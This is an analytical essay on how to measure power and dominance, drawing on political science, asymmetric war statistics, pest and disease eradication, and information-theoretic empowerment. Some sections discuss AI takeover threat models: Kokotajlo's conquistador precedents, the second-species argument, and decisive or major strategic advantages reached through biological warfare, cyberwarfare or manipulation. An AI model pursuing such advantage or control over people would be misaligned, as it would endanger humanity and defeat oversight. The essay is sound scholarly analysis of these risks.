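Dahl confined the definition to relations between people, but we can adapt it by replacing "B does *x*" with "the outcome A wants comes about" and assuming that B resists throughout. Builders who want to put a car park over an ant nest might have a 0.99 probability of getting it if they try and almost 0 if they don't. The colony's score is about 0, because the chance that the land stays as it is hardly depends on whether the ants attack the builders. A comparison needs both calculations, because each side can have power over the other. The factory might have some power over its regulator if it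 can threaten to close and put 500 people out of work.

A high *M* doesn't always mean that A has won a conflict. A householder who pays a plumber gets the plumber to fix a leak the plumber would otherwise have left unfixed, and both are pleased with the result. For the conflict test, *x* should be something that leaves B worse off than if A had left B alone.

*M* is also hard to compare across different matters. Dahl could get ten students to attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, and the New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought it impossible to say whether he or the police had more power without treating the two groups and the two kinds of behaviour as comparable. The problem arose in a study of 34 United States senators by Dahl and two colleagues, in which Pat McCarran ranked near the top for influence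 on tax and economic policy and near the bottom for foreign policy.

That study also had what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. The researchers had no record of what senators did before each vote, so they relied on the votes. A senator who waited to see which side would win and then joined it would have looked extremely influential.

### What prevailing costs

Two agents can have the same *M* even if one prevails easily and the other only by giving up a lot. John Harsanyi (1962), in *Measurement of social power, opportunity costs, and the theory of two-person bargaining games*, argued that a measure of power must include both the cost to A of acquiring or using its power over B and the cost to B of refusing to do what A wants. He called the second cost the strength of A's power because it measures B's incentive to comply.

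Suppose a campaign group also wants the factory to stop discharging dye and can organise a boycott. Stopping would cost the factory £100,000. The figures below are invented.

| | Regulator | Campaign group |
|---|---|---|
| Probability the factory stops if they act | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability it stops if they do not | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Dahl's *M* | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cost of acting | £5,000 | £400,000 |
| Cost to the factory of refusing | £2 million | £150,000 |

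With £2 million each to spend, the regulator could do this to 400 factories and the campaign group to only five. If the cost of stopping rose to £300,000, the factory would have good reason to defy the group but not the regulator. The two have equal power over this factory today, but the regulator has much more strategic power.

David Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that Dahl accepted Harsanyi's correction and went out of his way to welcome his work in *Who Governs?* (1961), though it had appeared too late for Dahl to use. Baldwin finds it puzzling that neither edition of Lukes's book on power mentions Harsanyi's work. We can't measure different species' losses in a common unit, but we can still compare each side's losses with what it has left.

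### Conflicts that leave no record

The weaker side often gives way before a conflict starts. Tenants who expect to lose in court may pay a bill they think is unfair, and the landlord's record will show no disputes. The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this in 1937 as the rule of anticipated reactions, and later devoted a chapter to it in *Man and His Government*.

Dahl's original measure has trouble with cases where A never has to act, because it compares what B does when A acts with what B does when A doesn't. Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition in 1976, after his student Jack Nagel proposed looking at A's preferences instead of A's actions. The revised definition compares what B does when A wants *x* with what B does when A does not. Suppose a legislature passes a certain kind of tax bill with probability 0.6 if the president favours it and 0.05 if the president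 opposes it, because its leaders don't bother with bills they expect the president to veto. The difference is 0.55, even if the president never vetoes anything.

This is close to the repaired satisfaction test and needs the same care. A president and a legislature from the same party may simply like the same bills. Anticipation can also be mistaken. An army that exists mostly on paper gives its owner real influence over a frightened neighbour, but only until someone challenges it.

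This test can also fail to detect A's power when A keeps an issue from coming up for decision. For *Who Governs?*, Dahl studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and judged people influential if they got proposals adopted or blocked. He found that different people were influential in each area. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method would miss anyone who could prevent a proposal from being considered. In their next article, *Decisions and Nondecisions*, they attributed the lack of general findings about community power partly to confusion about what power is.

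Baldwin replies that the objection applies to one of the six ways Dahl measured influence in New Haven and leaves the 1957 definition untouched. This seems right, since *x* could be "the council votes on the tenants' proposal", and a chairman who can reduce the probability of a vote from 0.8 to 0.1 has a lot of power over whether it happens. But the definition does not help anyone find such cases. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) adds that the idea of a nondecision combines covert control with a general bias in how institutions work. Only covert control is clearly an agent's power, since someone who merely benefits from the bias may be lucky, in Barry's sense.

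People may also stay silent about an issue because they prefer things as they are. Matthew Crenson studied why air pollution stayed off the political agenda in Gary, Indiana, a steel town, and Lukes took this as a case of power working against people's interests. Baldwin objects that Lukes assumed there was no trade-off between pollution and unemployment. If cleaner air would have meant losing their jobs, some steelworkers may have preferred to live with the pollution. To count Gary as a conflict that the steel company won, an observer needs evidence of what the workers would have chosen if they could have brought the issue to a decision.

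### Stakes, chosen battles and cycles

Who wins a conflict depends partly on how much each side cares. Suppose a barrister and a retired neighbour disagree about a hedge. The barrister could win in court but doesn't think the hedge is worth the time, so the neighbour prevails. If the dispute were about the barrister's house, the barrister would probably win. A fair comparison of two agents would therefore include disputes that matter more to one agent, disputes that matter more to the other, and some that matter about equally to both.

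An agent can also improve its record by contesting only the disputes it expects to win. Suppose A could win three of ten possible disputes with B and contests only those three, while C could win seven of the same ten and contests all ten. A wins every dispute it contests and C wins only 70%, even though C is more powerful with respect to these disputes. A high win rate is therefore weak evidence of dominance unless we also know how many disputes the agent left uncontested.

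Even a complete record of contests may not yield a ranking. A may beat B, and B beat C, while C beats A. Three dice provide a simple example. Each die has three numbers, and each number appears on two faces:

- die A has 2, 4 and 9;
- die B has 1, 6 and 8;
- die C has 3, 5 and 7.

Die A rolls higher than die B in five of the nine equally likely combinations. B beats C equally often, and so does C against A. All three dice average 5, so their averages don't predict which one wins.

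Similar cycles could occur in war. A guerrilla force might outlast a distant democracy's army, that army could easily destroy a dictator's tanks, and the dictator could defeat the guerrillas by emptying the villages that feed them. Dahl points out that a ranking by *M* can't contain cycles, because *M* is a single number. But that ranking compares how well actors can influence equivalent third parties, so it doesn't predict who would win if the actors fought each other.

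### Wars between strong and weak sides

Wars provide the best statistics on conflicts between very unequal parties. Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined wars since 1800 with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year on average. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the larger side's product because great powers usually have commitments elsewhere. If the result was still at least five times the other side's product, he called the war asymmetric. Arreguín-Toft's later book of the same title gives these results:

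| Period | Asymmetric wars | Strong side won | Strong side did not win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 65.1% | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 48.8% | 51.2% |

The strong side won 71.5% of 200 wars over the whole period to 2003. Superior resources therefore helped a great deal, but much less in recent decades than in the early nineteenth century.

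The coding makes the strong side's record look worse than it was, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. The remaining 51.2% therefore includes wars that the weak side did not win outright. Multiplying people by soldiers also exaggerates the inequality. A state with 3.2 times as many people and 3.2 times as many soldiers as its enemy qualifies as the strong side, although few people would call that advantage overwhelming.

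Arreguín-Toft describes the product of population and troop numbers as an imperfect stand-in for power. The defeats are therefore evidence that these numbers are a poor guide to who will prevail, as we would expect from Morriss's warning against reducing power to resources.

Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) attributed large countries' defeats by weaker opponents to unequal stakes. Insurgents in Algeria or Vietnam could not invade France or the United States, so the war never threatened the larger country's survival. For the insurgents, who were already living under occupation, the war was total. The larger country could not mobilise fully for a limited war, and political opposition at home grew as the costs mounted. At the peak of the ground war in 1968, less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population was serving in Vietnam. France destroyed the organisation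 of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement, in the Battle of Algiers, but still gave up the war within four years.

Mack's account explains how a side can win a war while losing most of the battles. It also limits what we can infer from the result. North Vietnam determined who would govern the South, but it could not have chosen a government for the United States. The American defeat shows that the United States could not secure one outcome with the sacrifices it was willing to make. This was a real limit on its power, and one that could not be predicted from the 1965 force ratio of about 50 to 1.

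Arreguín-Toft raises several objections to Mack's argument about unequal stakes. Strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital, as Britain did in South Africa when it came to believe its hold on India depended on the Cape. Unequal stakes also can't easily explain why strong sides have lost more often over time, since power was just as unequal in the earlier wars.

His own explanation is that the outcome depends on whether the two sides use the same strategic approach. A direct approach aims to destroy the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one, such as guerrilla warfare or the bombing of civilians, aims to break the enemy's will. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but only 37% of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with different approaches also lasted longer, an average of 4.9 years compared with 2.7, which gave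 opposition at home more time to grow.

This is good evidence that strategy matters, but strategy explains only a little of the trend. The share of wars with different approaches rose from 5.9% in 1800–1849 to 22.2% in 1950–1998. At the win rates above, that change would reduce the strong side's overall success rate by about six percentage points, but the rate fell by 39. Most of the fall must have other causes, and Arreguín-Toft discusses several candidates, including the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism.

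Anticipated reactions affect these figures too. A weak state that expects to lose may concede without fighting, and its concession will not appear in a list of wars. Wars in which the weak side had some reason for hope are therefore probably overrepresented, and strong states may prevail in a larger share of all their disputes with weak ones than the table suggests.

### The conquistadors

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argues that an agent can take over without first having more power than everyone else combined. He gives three examples in which the winning side had far fewer soldiers. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with about 1,000 Spanish troops. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and conquered the Inca empire. Afonso de Albuquerque captured important trading ports around the Indian Ocean for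 Portugal at roughly the same time. Kokotajlo attributes these victories to the Europeans' better technology and better understanding of strategy and diplomacy.

One historical objection is that disease accounted for much of the Spanish victory. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, killing many people on all sides and wrecking the Aztec chain of command. The Spaniards brought the disease but did not plan the epidemic or control it. To the extent that they won because of smallpox, their victory is evidence of luck more than of power.

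Afonso's conquests are a partial answer to this, because disease gave the Portuguese no comparable help in Asia. But Afonso took ports, a much smaller achievement than conquering an empire, so his success can't show that Cortés and Pizarro would have won without smallpox.

The other objection is that crediting Cortés with the victory overlooks his local allies. By Kokotajlo's figures, between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors fought alongside Cortés in the final assault, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. Spaniards made up about 1% of the attacking army. Many of the native warriors came from Tlaxcala, a city that had been thinking about rebelling before Cortés arrived. It would be at least as accurate to say that a coalition of the Aztecs' enemies won the battle with Spanish help.

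This second objection matters less than it seems to, because recruiting allies is a strategic ability. The Spaniards, though few in number, later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. The Tlaxcalans are therefore among the winners if the conflict test stops in 1521, but among the losers if it continues for a few more decades. The case for Spanish power rests largely on this later period.

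We can't use the three cases to estimate how often small forces succeed, because Kokotajlo chose them for their success. An estimate would have to include expeditions that failed. Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, said that the cases prove nothing about AI, and later reported in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that reading more history had not changed his overall opinion. The cases do show that a very small force can end up ruling an empire when its opponents are divided and an epidemic is under way.

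### The second-species argument

Human success in conflicts with animals is the starting point for a common argument about AI. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024) sets it out roughly as follows:

1. When humans and other animals want to use the same land in different ways, humans usually get what they want.
2. This is because humans have greater cognitive abilities.
3. AI systems will come to have greater cognitive abilities than humans.
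4. Humans will therefore lose control over the future, and it will lose most of its value.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this worry "the gorilla problem". Carlsmith likes the argument as a two-sentence explanation of the risk but says it is far from airtight.

The first premise applies the conflict test directly, and it is true wherever people care enough to contest the land. Pests and germs survive in fields and cities, but people decide where those fields and cities go.

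The second premise is much weaker. Cleverer animals don't generally dominate less clever ones, as they should if cognitive ability decided such conflicts. AI Impacts notes that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious sense. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees don't control the forests they share with leopards, which sometimes kill them. It also suggests that some qualitative difference separates humans from all other animals.

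Several readers of that post thought the difference was accumulated culture, the knowledge that people pass on and add to over generations. The timing supports them. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, but farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000. For roughly 94% of the species' history, people with brains much like ours did not farm and had far less control over land than people have now.

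One reader cites further evidence from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory. European explorers often died when stranded in places where local hunter-gatherers lived comfortably, although the explorers were presumably no less intelligent. Some isolated societies lost the ability to make complex things such as boats once their populations became too small, which suggests that numbers matter partly because large populations are better at preserving knowledge. Ants are also numerous, but they achieve much less because they lack accumulated knowledge.

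But culture itself depends on cognition, because learning reliably from other people takes unusual cognitive abilities. Chimpanzees given a library would not live any differently. Another reader argues that even the earliest modern humans depended on inherited techniques for cooking and grinding food, which suggests that the capacity for culture is much older than farming. The second premise would be better if it said that humans prevail because they can learn from one another, have done so for thousands of years, and cooperate in very large numbers.

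Greater intelligence doesn't guarantee victory in a particular conflict either. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly can't swerve will beat a cleverer one who can, because the cleverer driver's best response is to swerve.

With the second premise revised, the third would have to be that AI systems will surpass humans at accumulating knowledge and working together. That is not obviously less likely than the original. Training a human expert takes 20 or 30 years, while an AI system can be copied in minutes, and language models begin with much of what people have written down. But the analogy with chimpanzees is weaker, because chimpanzees cannot read human books, while people can learn from what AI systems discover and use those systems themselves.

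*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* questions whether accumulating knowledge faster would matter as much as being able to accumulate it at all. In reply, a reader imagines someone who is awake only one day a month while everyone else lives normally. That person could understand any single development but would soon be overwhelmed by the number of them. If AI systems worked that much faster than people, people might lose conflicts to them even if people were just as good at learning from one another.

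## Whether a dominant party must have ended the trouble the other side causes

Mosquitoes still infect hundreds of millions of people with malaria every year, so one can reasonably ask in what sense humans dominate them. This question assumes the removal test, which counts A as dominant over B only if A has ended the trouble B causes it. The test is stricter than asking whether A wins the conflicts it contests, since A could win the same conflict every year and still fail. The rationale is that an agent fully in charge would presumably not have to keep fighting.

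"Trouble" here can mean the harm rabbits do to a gardener by eating lettuces, or the harm rabbits themselves suffer from foxes and disease. Most people who use the test mean the first. But someone could also judge the gardener's dominance by whether the rabbits' own problems go unsolved unless the gardener decides to help.

Many of the best-documented cases involve microbes, which are agents only in a loose sense. Although a bacterium has no plan, when people use a drug against it, the variants that happen to survive multiply, and the result resembles a counter-move. Microbes are therefore useful for studying what people can achieve against opposition. But they can't anticipate, bluff or negotiate, so human success against them is weaker evidence of how people would do against an opponent that can.

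### Why trouble persists

A may not have ended the trouble for any of these reasons:

- A cannot end it by any means available in the time allowed.
- A could end it, but only at a price it finds too high.
- A does not care enough to try.
- A depends on B for something else.
- Ending it would damage other things A values.

A's failure to end the trouble B causes clearly counts against A's power only if A is unable to end it. Needing to make a large sacrifice counts in part, because an agent that must give up a lot for an outcome has less power than one that can get it by giving up little, as Harsanyi argued. Indifference doesn't count. A householder who leaves the spiders in the shed alone is not weaker than the spiders. Dependence on B and side effects are harder to classify, since a more powerful agent might find a substitute for B or a more precise weapon. They limit what A can do, but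 they don't show that B could stop A.

We can separate these reasons by asking what would happen if A wanted the trouble to end much more than it does now.

### Infectious diseases

People have eradicated two infectious diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in cattle. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, more than 200 years after Benjamin Jesty gave his family cowpox to protect them from it. Rinderpest followed in 2011. For most of those two centuries people knew how to prevent smallpox but lacked the organisation and money to do it everywhere at once. The smallpox virus also lived only in humans, a weakness that many other viruses lack.

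Measles persists even though it has the same weakness and a good vaccine exists. Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026) gives WHO's estimate of 72,000 deaths in 2025, 91% fewer than in 2000. Nearly 10 million people caught the disease. In rich countries 91% of children received both doses, compared with 57% in poor ones. Humans plainly have the means to protect far more children than they do, but they are not a single agent that can decide to do so. It would be fairer to say that many governments can each end measles at home, but nobody can make all of them do it.

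Malaria is a harder case. WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025) estimates that there were 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the deaths in its African region. Governments and donors spent $3.9 billion on malaria that year, against a target of $9.3 billion for 2025. The missing $5.4 billion is about 0.005% of the world's annual output. Much of the trouble therefore persists because the people who could pay the rest do not care enough to. Forty-seven countries have eliminated the disease, and progress can be fast where it is still common. Burkina Faso's reported malaria deaths fell from around 3,500 to just under 2,000 in a single year, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026).

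Money would not necessarily end malaria, though. The global strategy aimed to cut deaths to 4.5 per 100,000 people, about a third of the 2024 rate, rather than to zero. Resistance also makes existing tools less effective. Chloroquine failed, and then sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine did too. WHO now reports confirmed or suspected drug resistance in at least eight African countries, including partial resistance to the artemisinin drugs that replaced those two. Mosquitoes in 48 countries resist pyrethroids, the insecticides on most bed nets.

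Bacteria pose the same problem on a larger scale. Drug-resistant bacterial infections directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019. Of these cases, this is the best evidence that humans really cannot end the trouble, because if they cared more they would naturally use a drug more widely, and that also speeds up resistance. New drugs can restore the advantage, but nobody knows how to make one that bacteria will never resist.

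### A pest that came back

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, deer, pets and occasionally people. In the early 1950s American scientists showed that sterilising flies with radiation could control it. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male has no offspring, and releasing enough sterile males makes the wild population collapse. The US Department of Agriculture's *New World Screwworm Ready Reference Guide* describes how this method cleared the southeastern states by 1959 for $10 million. A second campaign, in the Southwest, cost $32 million and succeeded in 1966.

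But flies kept arriving from Mexico. In 1976 they infested almost 1.5 million cattle in Texas, about a fifth of the state's herd. The American and Mexican governments then pushed the fly back to Mexico's southern border by 1986. Later campaigns drove it as far as Panama, where regular releases of sterile flies kept it from spreading north.

That barrier failed after a surge of cases in Panama in 2023. The fly spread through Central America and Mexico, and on June 3 USDA (2026) confirmed that larvae had infested a three-week-old calf in Zavala County, Texas. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) reports 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by November 29, including 104 that month. Davies's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) reported that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response. In August, according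 to USDA, a factory in Panama was producing about 100 million sterile flies a week and one in Mexico was working up to the same output. A Texas factory that should produce 300 million a week was still under construction.

Under a strict removal test, the United States dominated the screwworm in 1966, did not in 1976, did again for several decades, and lost its dominance in June 2026. That is hard to believe because the same method was available throughout and still works. The country had too few factories when it needed them. KEDT lists illegal livestock trade, more movement of animals and gaps in surveillance among the causes of the fly's return, and these are all failures of people to control what other people do.

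A powerful agent that has removed a threat must therefore keep spending resources to stop it from returning. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said of measles that elimination "must be defended", and 11 countries that had once eliminated it had large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025. An agent that stops this work may have become careless or may lack the resources to continue, and only a lack of resources would mean that it had lost power.

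### Fire ants and emus

The removal test gives its most awkward result for ants. Red imported fire ants reached the United States through Mobile, Alabama, and federal and state governments began a joint control campaign in 1957. From 1962 to 1978 they treated more than 140 million acres with the pesticide mirex. The Environmental Protection Agency acknowledged in testimony to Congress that the ants had spread widely despite this intensive effort, and it cancelled mirex's registration in 1978. In 1989 an entomology researcher told the Los Angeles Times (*Pesky Fire Ant Defies Eradication Efforts*) that people could control the ants but not eradicate them. The ants occupied 270 million acres at the time, and the University of Tennessee now puts the figure at more than 367 million.

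Success would also have had side effects, because fire ants eat ticks, termites and many crop pests. The Texas Observer (1976) cites a study of part of Louisiana where sugarcane borers multiplied after mirex killed most of the fire ants, and crop losses were 69% that year. Some farmers would therefore have been worse off if the campaign had worked. But side effects can't explain the whole failure, because the government tried hard for years and the ants spread anyway.

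The United States has so far been unable to eradicate fire ants. If dominance required removal, Americans would not dominate fire ants, even though they can destroy any particular nest, build a town where they like and keep the ants out of most buildings. It is more sensible to treat eradication as one outcome that humans cannot bring about, at least for now, and to weigh it against all the outcomes they can.

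Australia may still succeed where the United States failed, because its infestation is much smaller. The national programme treats a ring around the infested part of Queensland and plans to eradicate the ants by 2032 by gradually shrinking that ring, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Red imported fire ants in Australia*. Governments committed A$592.8 million over four years, or about A$148 million a year, but the Invasive Species Council, a campaign group, thinks the programme needs A$200–300 million a year, according to Professional Pest Manager's *Independent Review into Fire Ant Eradication Program*. The Queensland Government (2026), which blames its predecessor, says the ants broke through containment lines and spread across more than 800,000 hectares.

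Analysts cited in AAP's *Fatal flaws grim warnings about fire ant program* estimate that the ants could cost Australia up to A$2 billion a year if they spread. Even the higher budget campaigners want would be worth paying to prevent that. If Australia fails to eradicate the ants because it didn't spend another A$100 million a year, the failure will mostly reflect its priorities. Failure with full funding would be better evidence that nobody can eradicate them.

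Australia's 1932 operation against emus is a more famous failure, but weaker evidence. Soldiers with two machine guns went to Western Australia to stop about 20,000 emus from ruining wheat farms. The birds scattered, and after about a month the soldiers had, by their own count, killed just under 1,000 with almost 10,000 rounds. This shows that machine guns are a poor way to control emus, but two machine guns were a tiny part of what Australia could have used. In 1934, farmers claimed more than 57,000 bounties for dead emus in six months.

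### Problems that only the stronger party can solve

The other version of the removal test uses B's problems instead of A's. B's unsolved problems are poor evidence that A is dominant, because A may not be able to solve them either. Ants get fungal infections that no human doctor can treat, and nobody would count them as a sign of human power.

Better evidence of A's power over B is that B's problem gets solved only when A chooses to solve it. In 2016, screwworms reached the Florida Keys and infested the endangered Key deer. Officials released sterile flies, and by early 2017 the outbreak was over. The deer could not have ended it themselves, and it probably would have continued if people had decided that saving them wasn't worth the expense. This is a case of decisiveness because what happened to the deer depended on what people wanted.

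Controlling the solution to one of B's problems is not enough for A to dominate B if B can go elsewhere. A patient may recover only if a surgeon agrees to operate, but the patient can find another surgeon, complain to the hospital or refuse the operation. The surgeon also has little say over the rest of the patient's life. If the country had only one surgeon, who could demand anything in return for operating, that surgeon would have much more power. Dominance therefore depends on whether A controls the solutions to many of B's problems and whether B has another way to get them.

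A's unsolved problems limit its power in general, but not necessarily its power relative to B. People can't stop themselves from ageing, which greatly limits their power-to, but ants can't either, so ageing doesn't narrow the difference in power between people and ants. A's problems affect the comparison if B causes them, if B alone can solve them, or if they use up resources that A would need against B. For instance, a government fighting a civil war has fewer soldiers to send abroad.

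Counting unsolved problems would also make ambitious agents seem less powerful than they are. For the same reason, the ruler of most of a continent ranked below a contented villager under the looser satisfaction test.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

Writers on AI risk have proposed thresholds for dominance that a party can meet without having ended the trouble others cause. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages sufficient for an AI to achieve "complete world domination". Because this definition depends on what the AI could do, an AI might meet it while leaving every government in office and every mosquito alive. It would then fail the removal test despite being more powerful than everyone else together.

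Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, proposes a weaker threshold called a major strategic advantage, which is enough "to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". A catastrophic risk is one of serious damage to human well-being worldwide and at least ten million deaths. Sotala notes that an AI could reach this level without being better than people at everything, for example through skill at biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people. An AI might also act early, despite a poor chance of taking over, if it expected a rival AI to act first.

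The two thresholds measure different things, because an agent can be able to do enormous damage without being able to win. Germany in 1939 had a major strategic advantage by this definition, since it went on to cause far more than ten million deaths, but within six years it had lost the war and its government. The definition also needs a time limit, because malaria kills ten million people in about 16 years at its current rate, and the malaria parasite is not close to dominating anyone.

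A decisive advantage depends on the opponents as well as the agent. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, because the dominant party may have to be safe from any attack anyone could later make.

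The American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 is a good test of this. In a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one reader suggested that the United States could have attacked Soviet cities, built more bombs while the Soviet Union was off balance, and dominated the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so the loss of a few cities might only have led it to occupy the rest of Europe. The reply seems right about the first year, when there were very few bombs. The United States never attempted such an attack, and it is much less clear whether a larger stockpile would have been decisive.

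Paul Christiano raised a related difficulty in the same discussion. Governments might well confiscate the assets of a company that became economically dominant through AI. The company's wealth would therefore give it a decisive advantage only if it could also defend that wealth.

### When the stronger party needs the weaker

People could probably wipe out honeybees, but they have good reason to protect them, because bees pollinate crops. Gut bacteria help people digest food and get somewhere to live in return. Some people argue from such cases that greater capability makes a weaker party easier to destroy, but also easier to avoid or cooperate with, so we shouldn't assume that a very powerful AI would choose destruction.

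This is a good argument against inferring what an agent will do from what it can do. It also gives a reason why trouble may persist without any weakness in A. For example, beekeepers put up with stings because they want honey, so being stung doesn't show that they are weak.

But A's dependence on B gives B much less power than one might expect, because B may be unable to threaten to withhold what A needs. Factory workers gain power from their employer's dependence on them because they can strike. Bees cannot make farmers use fewer pesticides by threatening to stop pollinating. They mostly benefit from what Dowding calls systematic luck, and people set the terms to suit themselves. Cattle are numerous because people need them, but it would be odd to say that they share power with the farmer who sends them to slaughter.

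Dependence can also end. Most farmers who once needed horses to pull ploughs stopped keeping them after buying tractors. Even gut bacteria are less essential than they seem, since laboratory animals raised without any can live on a suitable diet. A more capable agent is more likely to find substitutes, so growth in capability may remove old reasons to cooperate as it creates new ones. People ignore most species most of the time, but they have still destroyed many rainforest species without intending any harm.

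### A graded replacement for the removal test

The removal test gives a yes or no answer to what is really a matter of degree. Three estimates, all for a stated period, would be more useful:

1. How great a loss can B impose on A, compared with what A has?
2. What would it cost A to halve that loss?
3. Could A survive without B, and how much worse off would it be?

Requiring A to halve the trouble is a better standard than requiring A to end it, because the last few cases of a disease or pest are often extremely expensive to find. It also gives A credit for control that falls short of eradication, as with fire ants. The third estimate prevents a mistake about partners such as bees, whose removal would cost little money but have disastrous effects.

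The screwworm and the United States have good enough data to try this. USDA took the infestation rates in Texas in 1976 and the cost of each case, then adjusted the cost for inflation. A similar outbreak in 2024 would have cost producers about $733 million and the Texan economy $1.8 billion. That calculation keeps the 1976 herds, although Texas now has about 12 million cattle instead of 7.2 million, and far fewer sheep and goats. Applying the old infestation rates to today's herds gives:

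| | Animals | Share infested | Cost per case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle | 12 million | 20.6% | $452 | $1.12 billion |
| Sheep and goats | 655,000 | 9.1% | $180 | $0.01 billion |

Producers would therefore lose about $1.1 billion a year, and the Texan economy about $2.8 billion if the wider losses rose in proportion. A Texas animal health official quoted in Pork Business' *New World Screwworm* values freedom from the fly at $3.7 billion a year for the whole country. Doubling this to allow for an unusually bad outbreak gives $7.4 billion, or less than 0.03% of national output. USDA (2025) warned that the fly threatened more than $100 billion of economic activity, but this figure appears to cover all activity tied to cattle and other livestock, which no plausible outbreak would destroy entirely.

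To halve the loss, the government would mainly need more sterile flies. AgWeb's *USDA to Invest $750 Million* gives the planned cost of the Texas factory, or under $40 million a year if it lasts 20 years. If breeding and releasing the flies, inspecting animals and helping other countries cost another $500 million a year, a deliberately high guess, the government would spend about $540 million a year to avoid losses of $3.7 billion, saving about seven dollars for each dollar spent. The 1962–1966 campaign also cost less than the losses it was meant to stop. It cost $32 million in total, while producers in the Southwest had been losing $50–100 million every year.

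The estimate for the next twelve months would be much worse, because an unfinished factory can't produce flies, however much money is spent. This limit on American power is real but temporary. The country survived without screwworms for decades, and its ranchers welcomed their absence.

A full comparison also needs the estimates for the fly. People have shown that they can eliminate it north of Panama, which is most of its former range in North America. The fly can halve that loss only by continuing to breed until people neglect the barrier again.

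## Measuring how much an agent can bring about

The satisfaction, conflict and removal tests all compare two agents directly. Another method is to calculate how much each agent can bring about separately, then compare the numbers. Researchers in information theory and machine learning have proposed several such measures. Each requires a model of the world that lists the possible states, the actions open to the agent, and the probability that each action leads to each later state. Other agents appear in the model only as part of the surroundings, although in some versions they respond.

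To compare the measures, suppose two agents, S and N, are travelling in a valley with four towns. S can take a train to either of two towns, and the trains always arrive. N has a balloon and can aim for any of the four, but 40% of the time the wind carries it to one of the four at random. N therefore reaches the intended town 70% of the time (60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%) and each of the others 10% of the time. Both agents stay in whichever town they reach. S has more reliable control and N has a wider range, so it isn't obvious which of them can bring about more.

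### Empowerment

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one quantity that would explain why a bacterium seeks sugar, a chimpanzee seeks status and a person seeks money. They thought sugar, status and money all give the agent more options. Counting the available actions would be a misleading measure of those options, because two actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions.

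Their solution treats the agent's actions as a message and the world as a noisy telephone line. Empowerment is the capacity of that line, meaning the largest amount of information that the agent's later observations could contain about its earlier actions:

empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of Σ *p*(*a*) *p*(*s*|*a*) log₂ [*p*(*s*|*a*) / *p*(*s*)]

Here *a* is a sequence of *n* actions, *s* is what the agent senses *n* steps later, and *p*(*s*) is the overall probability of sensing *s*. The sum is over every combination of *a* and *s*, and the maximum is over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose *a*. Empowerment is measured in bits. If *a* completely determines *s*, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can produce and tell apart, so an agent that can choose freely among eight such results has 3 bits of empowerment.

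S can bring about two distinguishable results, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. N would have 2 bits without wind. With the wind, someone who sees where N landed still has an average of 1.36 bits of uncertainty about where N was aiming, so N's empowerment is only about 0.64 bits.

Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in their introduction to the subject, *Empowerment* (2013), that empowerment covers only what an agent could do, and that the mix of actions in the formula does not predict how the agent will behave. The measure therefore avoids Morriss's exercise fallacy. It also excludes luck, so someone whose ballot nobody counts has 0 bits of empowerment over the election, no matter how often they like the result.

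The original definition includes only effects that the agent can perceive. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that you can make a particular neuron fire. If you never perceive the result, you won't know you have this control, and it adds nothing to your empowerment. This restriction makes sense for a theory of how animals evolve, but not for a comparison of power, since a factory can poison a river without monitoring the water. Some later versions use the actual state of the world instead of the agent's observations.

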